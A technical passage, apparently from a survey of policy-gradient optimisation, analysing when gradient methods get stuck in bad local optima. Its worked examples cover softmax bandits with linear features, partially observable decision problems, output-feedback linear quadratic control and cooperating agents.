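It is unclear how high the floor is for networks trained in practice. Bhandari and Russo expect expressive classes such as deep networks to be approximately closed, but they do not measure the closure error. Agarwal and colleagues observe that modern machine learning methods often perform much better under a change of distribution than worst-case theory suggests, but they do not measure transfer error in a policy network. None of the later work discussed here reports the closure error of a large network.

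A full measurement is impractical because the definition takes the worst case over every policy the network can express. Measuring at a single trained policy is easier. With a simulator that can return to any visited state, one can try each action there, follow the current policy afterwards, and estimate the average one-step gain. Multiplying that gain by $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ gives an upper bound on the excess cost, whether or not training has reached a stationary point. A small measured gain would therefore be informative if one also had a bound on $\kappa$. In the two-state trap, the measured gain would be only 0.096, but the multiplier is 11, so the bound would be about 1.06.

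Such a test can assess a policy only after training. Predicting where training will end requires knowing the closure error of policies the algorithm has not yet reached. How well the features fit is not a dependable substitute, since approximation error can be a poor predictor of success even in problems with a single state.

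## One-state problems with too few features

A bandit problem has only one state, so most of the causes of failure described so far do not apply. There are no future costs to misjudge and no states to leave unvisited. Gradient methods can still get stuck if the policy computes its action scores from too few features. The papers on this subject maximise reward instead of minimising cost, and this section does the same, so the local optima here are maxima.

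Let action $a$ have expected reward $r(a)$ and feature vector $x_a$. A log-linear policy with parameters $\theta$ has action probabilities and expected reward

$$\pi_\theta(a)=\frac{e^{x_a\cdot\theta}}{\sum_b e^{x_b\cdot\theta}},\qquad V(\theta)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,r(a).$$

The expected reward is linear in the action probabilities but not in $\theta$. Bhandari and Russo's Theorem 1 requires that the one-step objective, which here is the expected reward, have no bad stationary points, and this premise can fail. The theorem's coverage premise always holds in a one-state problem, and its closure premise holds, at least in the limit, if the parameters can push the probability of the best action towards 1.

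### Interior maxima and plateaus

The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,\big[r(a)-V(\theta)\big]\,x_a.$$

It can be zero at finite parameters, or it can fade away as the parameters grow without limit.

In an example with maxima at finite parameters, five actions have the single features $-2,-1,0,1,2$ and the rewards $0,10,-20,11,0$. The expected reward has a local maximum of 1.07 at $\theta\approx-1.36$ and a higher one of 1.25 at $\theta\approx1.30$. Between them it dips to 0.19, because those policies often take the action that loses 20. Gradient ascent from $\theta=-0.1$ stops at the lower maximum. Closure fails here as well, since no value of $\theta$ makes the action worth 11 the most likely.

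A plateau arises when one action $i$ has nearly all the probability, which flattens the softmax gradient. If the next most likely action $b$ is much more likely than the rest,

$$\nabla V\approx\pi(b)\,\big[r(b)-r(i)\big]\,(x_b-x_i).$$

If $b$ is better than $i$, the policy moves towards $b$ and eventually leaves the plateau. If $b$ is worse, the policy moves away from it and may become increasingly concentrated on $i$.

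Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, proved that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions and features, even when the rewards are known exactly. The five-action example shows how this can happen. Take $n$ copies of it, give each copy its own parameter, and let one softmax choose among all $5n$ actions. At a stationary point with expected reward $V$, each parameter must be a stationary point of its own copy's sum

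$$\sum_a e^{x_a\theta}\,\big(r(a)-V\big).$$

For every $V$ between 1.07 and 1.25, this sum has one peak at a negative $\theta$ and another at a positive $\theta$. Each of the $2^n$ ways of choosing one peak for every copy therefore gives a local maximum. With 20 copies there are 100 actions, 20 parameters and over a million local maxima, only one of which is the global maximum.

(Chen, Gummadi and colleagues write the scores as a weight matrix times a feature vector, which seems to give each action its own weights. With one state that would allow any scores, and there would be no bad local maxima. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states the result for weights that all actions share.)

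Their experiments suggest that plateaus can matter more than local maxima in practice. They trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, treating each label as an action. Maximising expected reward directly gave a test error of 19.9%, compared with 10.4% for the usual log-likelihood objective. But after much longer training, every objective they tried except squared error reached about 6.5%, so maximising expected reward had slowed training without trapping it.

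### Three problems with the same feature vectors

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, compare problems with four actions and two features. The rewards are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each action is named after its reward here. All three problems use the same four feature vectors but assign them to different actions:

| Problem | Action 9 | Action 8 | Action 7 | Action 6 | Approximation error |
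|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 14.23 |
| B | (0, −2) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 14.32 |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 14.56 |

The approximation error is the distance from the reward vector to the closest linear function of the features. Every policy is within 3 of the best, so the additive error bounds from the previous section guarantee nothing here.

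Mei and colleagues ran ordinary softmax gradient ascent and a version of natural policy gradient from $\theta=(6,8)$, where the policy takes action 6 about 98% of the time. Both methods reached a reward of 9 on Problem A. In the run they plot, natural gradient took 85 iterations and softmax gradient took 8.5 million. On Problem B, softmax gradient ended at 8 and natural gradient at 9. On Problem C, the results were reversed.

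In Problem B, the scores of actions 9, 8, 7 and 6 are $-2\theta_2$, $\theta_2$, $-\theta_1$ and $2\theta_1$. The gradient is zero at $\theta\approx(-0.597,\,0.597)$, a saddle point where the expected reward is 7.5. The expected reward is at most 7.5 everywhere on the line $\theta_2=0.597$, which separates the plateau for action 8 above it from the plateau for action 9 below it. A policy moving from the first plateau to the second must therefore let its expected reward fall to 7.5 or less. Sufficiently small gradient steps never lower the reward, so they cannot take the policy from one to the other.

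Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* that softmax gradient ascent on Problem B never reaches the optimum from any start with $\theta_2>1$, whatever the step size. Actions 7 and 6 have opposite features, so lowering one score raises the other, and $e^{-\theta_1}+2e^{2\theta_1}$ is never below 2.38. These two actions always have enough probability for an increase in $\theta_2$ to raise the expected reward, since it shifts probability from them to action 8. So $\theta_2$ keeps rising, and action 9 always has less than a twentieth of action 8's probability.

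The assignment of features matters because the four vectors are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the corner with the second-highest score is adjacent to the one with the highest. In Problem B, action 8 is better than both its neighbours, whereas in Problems A and C every action except 9 has a better neighbour.

### When natural gradient succeeds

Mei and colleagues' version of natural gradient uses the least-squares update described earlier, fitted to the rewards with equal weight on every action. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the feature vectors, the fitted weights and the *projected rewards* are

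$$w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top r,\qquad \hat r=Xw.$$

In all three problems, $X^\top X$ is 5 times the identity matrix. For Problem A, $X^\top r$ is

$$9(0,-2)+8(-1,0)+7(0,1)+6(2,0)=(4,-11).$$

Dividing by 5 gives the update direction, and its inner product with each feature vector gives the projected rewards:

| Problem | Direction $w$ | Projected rewards of actions 9, 8, 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −2.2) | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 |
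| B | (1, −2) | 4, −2, −1, 2 |
| C | (0.6, −1.8) | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 |

(Mei and colleagues print the projected rewards for Problem C under the number of Problem B, with the wrong sign on the last entry.)

They prove that this method converges to the best action $a^*$ from every start if and only if $a^*$ has the strictly highest projected reward. The proof is short because the update never changes direction. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, the odds of $a^*$ against any other action $a$ are the initial odds multiplied by

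$$\exp\!\big(\alpha t\,[\hat r(a^*)-\hat r(a)]\big).$$

If every bracket is positive, all these odds grow exponentially and the probability of $a^*$ tends to 1. If one bracket is zero or negative, the corresponding odds never grow. In Problem A the smallest bracket is 2.8, for action 6. With a step size of 0.2, the odds of action 6 against action 9 therefore shrink by 43% per iteration.

The failure on Problem C depends on the regression having no constant term. Adding the same amount to every reward changes this fit, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies or the softmax gradient. With a constant term, the projected rewards for Problem C, apart from the constant, become 0.93, 0.53, −0.27 and −1.87, so action 9 ranks first, as it does in Problems A and B. The approximation errors for Problems A, B and C fall to 0.32, 1.58 and 0.63, and the largest is for Problem B, the one with the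 trap. These examples are therefore weaker evidence against approximation error than Mei and colleagues suggest.

Standard natural policy gradient also weights each action by its current probability, which brings back the trap in Problem B. Suppose action 8 dominates and actions 7 and 6 are both much more likely than action 9. The regression then fits the shortfalls of actions 7 and 6, which are 1 and 2. The resulting coefficients give action 9, the best action, a fitted shortfall of 4, so its probability falls even faster than those of actions 7 and 6. When all actions are weighted equally, natural gradient can leave the plateau only because its direction does not depend on the current policy, so it can continue while the expected reward falls to 7.5.

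### Preserving the order of the rewards

Mei and colleagues analyze the softmax gradient using the order of the rewards instead of their size. The features are *order-preserving* if some weights $w$ make the scores $x_a\cdot w$ rank the actions exactly as the rewards do. In Problem A, $w=(-1,-1)$ gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In Problem C, $w=(-3,-1)$ gives 3, 2, −1 and −6.

No weights put the actions of Problem B in the right order. Ranking action 9 above action 8 requires $-2w_2>w_2$, so $w_2$ must be negative. Ranking action 7 above action 6 requires $-w_1>2w_1$, so $w_1$ must also be negative. But then action 8 has the negative score $w_2$ and action 7 has the positive score $-w_1$, which puts them in the wrong order. For larger problems, linear programming can check whether suitable weights exist.

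Order preservation rules out interior stationary points. Write $r'(a)=x_a\cdot w$ for the order-preserving scores. The slope of the expected reward in the direction $w$ is the covariance of $r'$ and $r$ under the policy:

$$w\cdot\nabla V=\sum_{a<b}\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\big[r'(a)-r'(b)\big]\big[r(a)-r(b)\big].$$

The two brackets always have the same sign, so the slope is positive at every finite $\theta$ unless all rewards are equal. With small enough steps, the expected reward rises and converges, so the gradient tends to zero. This can only happen as the parameters grow without limit. If all rewards are different, the probability of one action then tends to 1.

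It remains to show that this action is the best one. Mei and colleagues add a *non-domination* condition, $x_a\cdot x_a>x_a\cdot x_b$ for all $b\ne a$, which means that setting $\theta=x_a$ gives action $a$ the highest score. Their theorem is that order preservation and non-domination together guarantee convergence to the best action from every start. They suppose, for contradiction, that the policy settles on a worse action $i$. If the runner-up is better than $i$, the expected reward would eventually exceed $r(i)$ and could not fall back to it. If the runner-up is worse than $i$, they argue that the runner-up's score falls and the best action's score rises until the best action overtakes the runner-up.

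The theorem is false, however. Lin and colleagues, who include most of the original authors, give a counterexample with three actions:

| Action | Reward | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | (0, −1) |
| Middle | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Worst | 0 | (1, 0) |

Both conditions hold. If learning starts at $\theta=(C,C)$ with $C$ large, the best, middle and worst actions have initial scores of $-C$, $1.2C$ and $C$. The middle action has almost all the probability, and the worst has most of the rest. The gradient therefore points along $(0.6,0.6)-(1,0)=(-0.4,0.6)$. A step of $(-0.4,0.6)$ lowers the worst action's score by 0.4 and the best action's by 0.6. The best action's score therefore stays below the worst action's, and with small steps the expected reward tends to 0.5. The error in the original proof is to treat the best action's own feature vector as an order-preserving direction. Here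 that vector gives the three actions scores of 1, −0.6 and 0, which put the worst action above the middle one.

Unlike the trap in Problem B, this failure comes from how the parameters encode the policies. With three actions, two features are enough to express every policy with positive probabilities, unless the three feature vectors lie on a line. The policy class therefore omits nothing important, and moving probability from the middle action to the best one would raise the reward at once. With a separate score for each action, softmax gradient ascent would reach the optimum. In Problem B, a different parameterization would not help an algorithm that only takes steps that raise the reward, because every path to action 9 through the policy class first lowers it.

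### The refined conditions

With three actions and order-preserving features, Lin and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent with a small enough step size reaches the best action from every start if

$$(x_2-x_3)\cdot(x_1-x_3)>0,$$

where the actions are numbered from best to worst. In geometric terms, the triangle formed by the three feature vectors must have an acute angle at the worst action. Moving away from the worst action towards the middle one then also raises the best action's score relative to the worst. If the angle is obtuse, they prove that some starting point always leads to failure. In the counterexample it is about 101 degrees. Moving the middle action's vector to $(-0.3,0.6)$ reduces it to about 70 degrees and removes the trap.

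The condition also implies that the softmax gradient can fail even when the approximation error is zero. Lin and colleagues give the feature vectors $(8,0)$, $(2,5)$ and $(2,1)$ to actions with rewards 12, 8 and 4. The weights $(1.5,1)$ reproduce the rewards exactly, so natural gradient succeeds. But the inner product above is $-4$, so the softmax gradient fails from some starting points. Mei and colleagues had already found a similar example, answering a question Agarwal and colleagues had left open.

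For any number of actions, Lin and colleagues consider every action $i$ together with two actions $j$ and $k$ that are worse than $i$. The two worse actions may be the same. Their condition is

$$(x_i-x_j)\cdot(x_1-x_k)\ge0,$$

with strict inequality if $i$ is the best action or if $j=k$. In other words, an update that favours a better action over a worse one must not lower the best action's score relative to any action worse than $i$. Separate scores for each action satisfy the condition.

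Lin and colleagues' convergence theorem for exact gradients also assumes order preservation, but their inequality already implies it. For large enough $M$, the sum of the vectors $M^k(x_1-x_k)$ over all actions $k$ gives order-preserving weights.

The proof again supposes that the policy settles on an action $a$ that is not the best. The expected reward approaches $r(a)$ from below, so it eventually stays between $r(a)$ and the reward of the next action down. For any action $k$ worse than $a$, one step of size $\alpha$ changes the logarithm of $\pi(1)/\pi(k)$ by

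$$\alpha\sum_i(x_i-x_a)\cdot(x_1-x_k)\,\pi(i)\,\big[r(i)-V\big].$$

For actions better than $a$, the last bracket is positive and the inner product is nonnegative. For actions worse than $a$, the last bracket is negative and the inner product is nonpositive, so no term is negative. The term for the best action is positive and is at least a positive constant times $\pi(1)$.

The odds of the best action against each action worse than $a$ therefore keep rising. Lin and colleagues also show that the total probability of the actions other than $a$ shrinks so slowly that its sum over all iterations is infinite, and so is the sum of $\pi(1)$. These odds must then grow without limit. Eventually the gain from taking the best action outweighs the loss from taking actions worse than $a$, which raises the expected reward above $r(a)$ and contradicts the assumption.

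Problem A satisfies the condition, which depends only on the features and the order of the rewards. The condition would therefore still hold if the best reward were 900 instead of 9, although the approximation error would rise to about 280, even with a constant term. This example is better evidence than the original comparison for the claim that a large error need not prevent convergence.

Problem C does not satisfy the condition, because $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(x_1-x_3)=-1$. The softmax gradient reached 9 there from the starting point that Mei and colleagues chose, but neither paper now has a valid theorem that covers every starting point. The conditions are not necessary either, since the softmax gradient reached the best action in another of Mei and colleagues' simulations, which had six actions and features that are not order-preserving.

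### Noisy rewards and convergence rates

In a real bandit problem the expected rewards are unknown. The algorithm samples one action from its policy and divides the noisy reward by the probability of that action to get an unbiased gradient estimate. Lin and colleagues prove that, under their condition, a small enough constant step size still leads to the best action with probability one. The noise fades as the policy settles, because the variance of the gradient estimate shrinks along with the gradient.

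After $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the expected shortfall from the best reward is at most

$$\frac{2}{\alpha\,c\,\mu\,T}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the gaps between rewards and between order-preserving scores, and $\mu$ depends on how small the best action's probability becomes during the run. The theorem assumes $\mu$ is positive, but $\mu$ could be extremely small, so the $1/T$ rate is compatible with the exponentially slow convergence that Li and colleagues found for softmax policies.

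This result also requires a tiny step size. For Problem A, with no observed reward above 9, the formula allows steps of at most about $5\times10^{-13}$. The formula depends on reward gaps that the algorithm is not given.

Lin and colleagues therefore prove a second result for any constant step size. The policy still converges to the best action with probability one, and from some point onwards the average shortfall over $T$ steps is of order $\ln T/T$. Larger steps can lower the expected reward, so the run may oscillate or stay on a plateau for a long time before it converges, and the theorem gives no bound on how long.

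The main step in both proofs is to compare the score of the best action with that of a rival. Expected updates and noise both change the difference between the two scores. Under the feature condition, the expected updates eventually favour the best action. The total noise grows only about as fast as the square root of the total expected progress, so the progress outweighs the noise in the long run.

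### From one state to many

Neither paper extends its convergence theorem to problems with many states. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the rewards with the optimal Q-function $Q^*$. Suppose some weights rank the actions correctly in every state according to $Q^*$, and the current policy is close enough to optimal that its Q-function gives the same ranking. The covariance argument then applies in each state, so the parameters keep advancing in the direction of those weights. This suggests the optimal policy attracts nearby policies. If the starting policy is far from optimal, its Q-function may rank the actions differently, in which case the argument no longer works.

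Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem shows that this gap matters. With $\gamma=0.8$, the optimal Q-function gives these costs:

| State | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.6 | 2 |
| Right | 3.6 | 0 |

Going right is better in both states, so a single shared score for going right preserves the order of $Q^*$. But the current policy's Q-function has this order only when the policy already goes right often enough. If the initial probability of going right is low, gradient descent ends at the bad local minimum. Preserving the order of $Q^*$ is therefore not enough for global convergence, even with only two actions. In a one-state problem with two actions, gradient descent on a log-linear policy can get stuck only if both actions have the same features.

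## Policies that see only part of the state

In the one-state problems, the programmer's choice of features restricts the policy class. In other problems, the policy class is restricted because the decision-maker cannot tell some states apart. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, each state produces an observation, possibly at random, and the decision-maker sees only that observation. A *memoryless* policy bases its action probabilities on the current observation alone. If every state produces the same observation, a memoryless policy is *blind*, meaning that it uses the same probabilities in every period.

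The cyclist who never checks the tyre and the decision-maker in Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem both follow blind policies. The two-state problem is unusual because its policy class is realisable, meaning that it contains an optimal policy. If the hidden information matters, the class contains no optimal policy, and two losses are possible. The first is the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy in the class, which no search within the class can close. The second is the gap between the best policy in the class and the policy at which gradient descent stops. Russo's bound for merged states limits the sum of the two, but only if states with the same observation have similar Q-values.

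### Why the best memoryless policy may be random

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, illustrate the first loss with two states that look the same. Action A leads to the second state and action B to the first, wherever the agent is now. Changing state has a cost of −1 (a reward), and staying put costs 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and runs equally likely to start in either state, the per-period costs are:

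| Policy | Per-period cost |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always changes it | −1 |
| Blind, but alternates A and B | −0.9 |
| Blind, chooses A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| Blind, always takes the same action | 0.9 |

If a blind policy takes A with probability $\alpha$, its per-period cost is $0.9\,(2\alpha-1)^2$. This cost is convex in $\alpha$, so gradient descent finds the best policy in the class, $\alpha=1/2$, and all the remaining loss comes from not seeing the state. Singh and colleagues multiply all costs by a factor $R$ and conclude that hiding the difference between just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, although the loss is always half the range of costs. Alternating actions recovers most of this loss, but the policy must remember its last action.

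The example also shows why gradient methods suit hidden states better than some alternatives. Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each observation and action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues prove that under partial observation these estimates depend on how the agent explores. With uniform exploration in this problem, the estimates for both actions converge to zero, and either deterministic choice then loses 0.9. A policy-gradient method can instead converge to the coin flip.

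*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that some optimal memoryless policy has limited randomness. Later versions of this result show that, after each observation, such a policy needs no more actions than there are states that can produce the observation. If an observation identifies the state, one action is enough.

### What the hardness results rule out

Finding the best memoryless policy can be hard for any algorithm. Littman showed in 1994 that the problem is NP-complete for deterministic memoryless policies. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that it is NP-hard for randomised ones, even those that ignore all observations. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve either problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

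The proof starts from a network of $n$ nodes, each with three neighbours. It is NP-hard to find the size of the largest *independent set*, a set in which no two nodes are neighbours. Vlassis and colleagues turn every node into both a state and an action. Action $j$ leads to state $j$, and it has a cost if $j$ is the current state or one of its neighbours. From the second period on, a blind policy $\pi$ therefore pays whenever two independent draws from $\pi$ clash, meaning that they are equal or adjacent. The probability of a clash is

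$$\pi^\top(G+I)\,\pi,$$

where $G$ has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and $I$ is the identity matrix. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest possible value is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest independent set. A policy attains it by choosing uniformly from that set. An algorithm that found the lowest cost would therefore also find $k$.

A smaller network, with unequal numbers of neighbours, shows how gradient descent can fail on such problems. Suppose five actions are split into a pair and a trio, and each action is a neighbour of every action in the other group but of none in its own. A policy that chooses uniformly from the pair clashes half the time, and one that chooses uniformly from the trio clashes a third of the time. But a policy that uses the pair can't move gradually to the trio, because an occasional trio action always clashes with the pair actions before and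 after it, whereas another pair action would clash only half the time. The pair is therefore a local minimum. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 1 per clash and uniformly random starts, its per-period cost is 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the trio.

The values $1/k$ and $1/(k+1)$ differ by more than $1/n^2$, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy, could tell them apart in polynomial time. Projected gradient descent would be such an algorithm if these problems were all gradient dominated with constants that grew polynomially with $n$. The hardness theorem therefore implies that, unless P = NP, not all of these problems are gradient dominated with such constants.

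The theorem does not show that a reasonably good policy is hard to find. Vlassis and colleagues leave the difficulty of approximation open, and their construction can't settle it for rough approximations, because the uniform policy's clash probability is within a factor of two of the best possible. Choosing all $n$ actions equally often gives a clash probability of $4/n$, and the best possible is at least $2/n$ because an independent set in such a network has at most $n/2$ nodes.

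Hardness does not explain the two-state trap either. An optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal in the current state. If a blind policy is optimal from every state, any action it takes is therefore optimal in every state, and evaluating each action in turn will find such an action. The two-state problem requires only two evaluations, yet gradient descent can still fail on it.

Vlassis and colleagues also identify an easy case, in which every action has a symmetric transition matrix and each state's cost is a fixed negative multiple of its starting probability. The long-run cost is then concave in $\pi$, so some deterministic policy is best, and evaluating each action is again enough to find it. But the two-state trap shows that a concave cost can still have bad local minima.

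### How many stationary points there can be

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe these problems through the discounted share of time $\eta(s,a)$ that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The per-period cost is linear in these shares. When the policy sees the state, the achievable shares form a polytope (a shape with flat faces), and a linear function on a polytope has no bad local minima. Hidden states add curved constraints. In the two-state problem, the odds of going left must be the same in both states, so

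$$\eta(\text{left},\text{go left})\,\eta(\text{right},\text{go right})=\eta(\text{left},\text{go right})\,\eta(\text{right},\text{go left}).$$

The achievable shares now lie on a curve from the always-left policy to the always-right one. The straight line between its ends does not follow the curve, and the cost along the curve rises before it falls.

As a function of the action probabilities, the cost is a ratio of two polynomials. Müller and Montúfar prove that if only the probabilities after one observation vary, the degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. The cyclist's problem shows the difference. From a firm start, the cost of pumping with probability $\theta$ is

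$$\frac{1+\theta}{1+2\theta}\ \text{ if the cyclist pumps only soft tyres},\qquad\frac{2+2\theta+6\theta^2}{2+3\theta}\ \text{ if the cyclist never checks.}$$

A ratio of degree one always rises, always falls or stays constant, so changing the policy in one visible state, with everything else fixed, can't make it rise and then fall. A ratio of degree two can change direction.

For blind policies with two actions, Müller and Montúfar show that the objective has at most $|S|$ critical points in the interior of the interval of action probabilities, plus the two endpoints, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This holds for almost all costs, transition probabilities and starting distributions. Any two local minima have a local maximum between them, so there are at most $(|S|+3)/2$ local minima. With two states, there can be at most two, and Bhandari and Russo's problem has two.

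They also treat noisy observations, assuming that there are as many observations as states and that the matrix of observation probabilities is invertible. For almost all costs, there are then no critical points in the interior of the policy class, so every stationary point gives some action zero probability after some observation. With two states, two observations and two actions, the policies form a square, and each edge has at most two critical points between its corners. The assumption fails when states are merged, because there are then fewer observations than states. None of these counts bounds the cost of a stationary point.

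### Output feedback in linear control

In linear quadratic control with full state, gradient descent finds the optimal linear rule. With *static output feedback*, the controller measures only some combinations of the state variables, $y=Cx$, and applies the control $u=-Ky$. Fatkhullin and Polyak (2020), in *Optimizing Static Linear Feedback*, study this problem in continuous time, where the state follows $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ and the cost is the integral of $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$. The gradient is

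$$2\,(RKC-B^\top X)\,Y\,C^\top.$$

Here $x^\top Xx$ is the cost-to-go, and $Y$ is the integral over time of the average of $xx^\top$. With full measurement, as in Fazel and colleagues' formula, the gradient is zero only when the bracket is zero, which means the policy equals its own improvement. With partial measurement, the product can be zero even when the bracket is not. The improved control, $-R^{-1}B^\top Xx$, generally depends on variables that the controller can't measure, so the class is not closed under policy improvement.

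One of Fatkhullin and Polyak's examples has a position $z$ and its first two derivatives as the state. Without control, the position follows $\dddot z+\alpha\ddot z+\dot z+z=0$, and the controller has a single gain $k$ on the measurement $5z+2\dot z+\ddot z$. With weights of 1 on each state variable and on the control, and uncorrelated starting values of variance 1, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Gains that stabilise the system | First local minimum | Second local minimum |
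|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.2<k<0$ or $k>1$ | 23.4 at $k\approx-0.13$ | 103.5 at $k\approx2.75$ |
| 1.4 | $k>-0.2$ | 17.5 at $k\approx-0.08$ | 86.3 at $k\approx1.85$ |

(Fatkhullin and Polyak print $\alpha$ with a minus sign, but their inequalities give these intervals for positive $\alpha$.)

When $\alpha=1$, gains between 0 and 1 make the system unstable. The cost tends to infinity at the edge of each stable interval, so a descent method that never raises the cost cannot leave the interval it starts in. When $\alpha=1.4$, the intervals join, but a peak of about 126 near $k=0.5$ still separates the two minima. Fatkhullin and Polyak prove that gradient descent with suitable step sizes converges to a stationary point, but the example rules out a general guarantee of reaching the optimum from every starting point.

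For systems with $n$ state variables, one input and one measurement, *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) bounds the number of separate stable intervals by $n/2$, rounded up. The example with $\alpha=1$ has two, the maximum for three state variables.

The number of disconnected regions can be much larger in *decentralised* control, where several controllers act on one system and each uses only some of the measurements. For $N$ independent copies of the example with $\alpha=1$, each with its own gain, the stabilising gains form $2^N$ disconnected regions. Each region has its own local minimum, and only one of these minima is global. Feng and Lavaei proved that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) adds a second construction. In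 continuous time, the set of stabilising gains is connected if the controller uses full-state feedback and the gains are unrestricted.

### Controllers with memory

A controller with memory can estimate what it does not measure. In *linear quadratic Gaussian* control, random noise disturbs both the motion and the measurements, and the controller keeps an internal state $\xi$:

$$\dot\xi=A_K\xi+B_Ky,\qquad u=C_K\xi.$$

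A controller's order is the number of internal variables it has. A full-order controller has as many internal variables as the system has state variables, which is enough to be optimal among all controllers. The classical solution combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, with the optimal linear rule for full-state control.

Different parameters can describe the same controller, because rescaling or mixing the internal variables doesn't affect its behaviour. In an example from *On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control* (2022), the optimal controllers include every pair $B_K=0.703\,T$, $C_K=-0.944/T$ with $T\neq0$. These pairs form two separate branches with the same cost. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, Tang, Zheng and Li (2021) prove that the stabilising full-order controllers form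 at most two regions and that a change of internal coordinates maps one to the other. Unlike the regions in the static problem, these contain the same controllers, so it doesn't matter which one gradient descent starts in.

Tang, Zheng and Li also prove that a stationary point is globally optimal if its controller is *minimal*, meaning that no internal variable is redundant. A redundant controller can be stationary without being optimal. If the system is stable on its own, one such controller has input gain $B_K=0$ and output gain $C_K=0$, so it does nothing. Changing either gain alone has no effect because the other is still zero. The gradient is therefore zero even if control would help.

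This left open whether a redundant controller could be a bad local minimum. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, prove that it cannot, because every local minimum of the full-order problem is globally optimal. Their proof adds an internal variable that decays at some rate and doesn't affect the cost, since it has no connection to the rest of the controller. Connecting it weakly through both an input gain and an output gain changes the cost, to second order, in proportion to the product of the two gains. Reversing the sign of one gain reverses the change, so some connection lowers the cost unless the factor of proportionality is zero. If the controller is suboptimal, this factor can be zero for all connections only at finitely many decay rates.

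The same argument gives a way to escape a bad stationary point. One can replace the redundant variables with disconnected ones that have random decay rates. With probability one, the cost then curves downwards in some direction at that point. The result gives no convergence rate, and it is weaker than Bhandari and Russo's Theorem 1 because it allows bad stationary points that are not local minima.

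With too little memory, bad local minima return. Zheng and Tang give a system with two state variables and a controller with one internal variable, so that its behaviour depends only on $a=A_K$ and the product $bc=B_KC_K$:

| $a$ | $bc$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −7.22 | −4.10 | 7.44 |
| −0.30 | 0.22 | 17.97 |

Both points are strict local minima in these two coordinates and lie in separate stable regions. Adding one disconnected internal variable to the worse controller turns it into a saddle point. In a second example, insufficient memory alone causes the loss. The best first-order controller is a global minimum of its class but has a cost of about 5.66, compared with about 5.60 for the best second-order controller.

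### Cooperating agents

Several agents may share one cost even though each sees only its own part of the state. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues prove in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that if each agent follows the gradient for its own parameters, the group performs gradient descent on the joint policy. The agents choose their actions independently, so the logarithm of the joint probability is a sum with one term per agent. To estimate its gradient, each agent therefore needs only its own observations and actions and the shared cost.

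Requiring agents to choose their actions independently restricts the policy class even when they all see the full state. Suppose two agents should both choose 0 half the time and both choose 1 the other half. They cannot do this by flipping separate coins, because their choices would differ half the time.

DeWeese and Qu give an example in which each of two agents is in state 0 or 1 and chooses its next state. The cost is −3 if both choose 0, −10 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ, plus 5 for each agent that changes state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and their starting distribution, the expected discounted total costs are:

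| | Agent 2 always chooses 0 | Agent 2 always chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 always chooses 0** | −24.2 | 5.0 |
| **Agent 1 always chooses 1** | 5.0 | −95.8 |

Both agents should always choose 1, but if both choose 0, switching just one of them to 1 raises the total cost by 29.2. Suppose each agent picks a number at random once per run and keeps it. An agent then gains from picking 1 only if the other picks 1 with probability above 22%, so if both probabilities start below that, gradient descent leads to the worse outcome, where both choose 0.

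The always-0 policy is also a trap when the agents draw a new action in each period. DeWeese and Qu attribute this to partial observation, but their figures suggest that the cause is the agents acting independently. When one agent chooses 1 for a single period and the other keeps choosing 0, the total cost rises by at least 2.5 in every joint state. Always choosing 0 would therefore remain a stationary point if both agents saw the joint state but still acted independently. If both are in state 1, staying there together for one period would lower the cost by 8, and a central controller choosing both actions could find this improvement. DeWeese and Qu's remedy also lets the agents change together, by drawing a joint policy and holding it for several periods.

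A joint policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no single agent can improve it by changing its own policy. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, prove that stationary points and Nash equilibria coincide if agents adjust their action probabilities directly and every state has enough coverage. Because their agents see the full state, each agent faces an ordinary decision process with a complete policy class when the other policies are fixed, and that process has no suboptimal stationary points.

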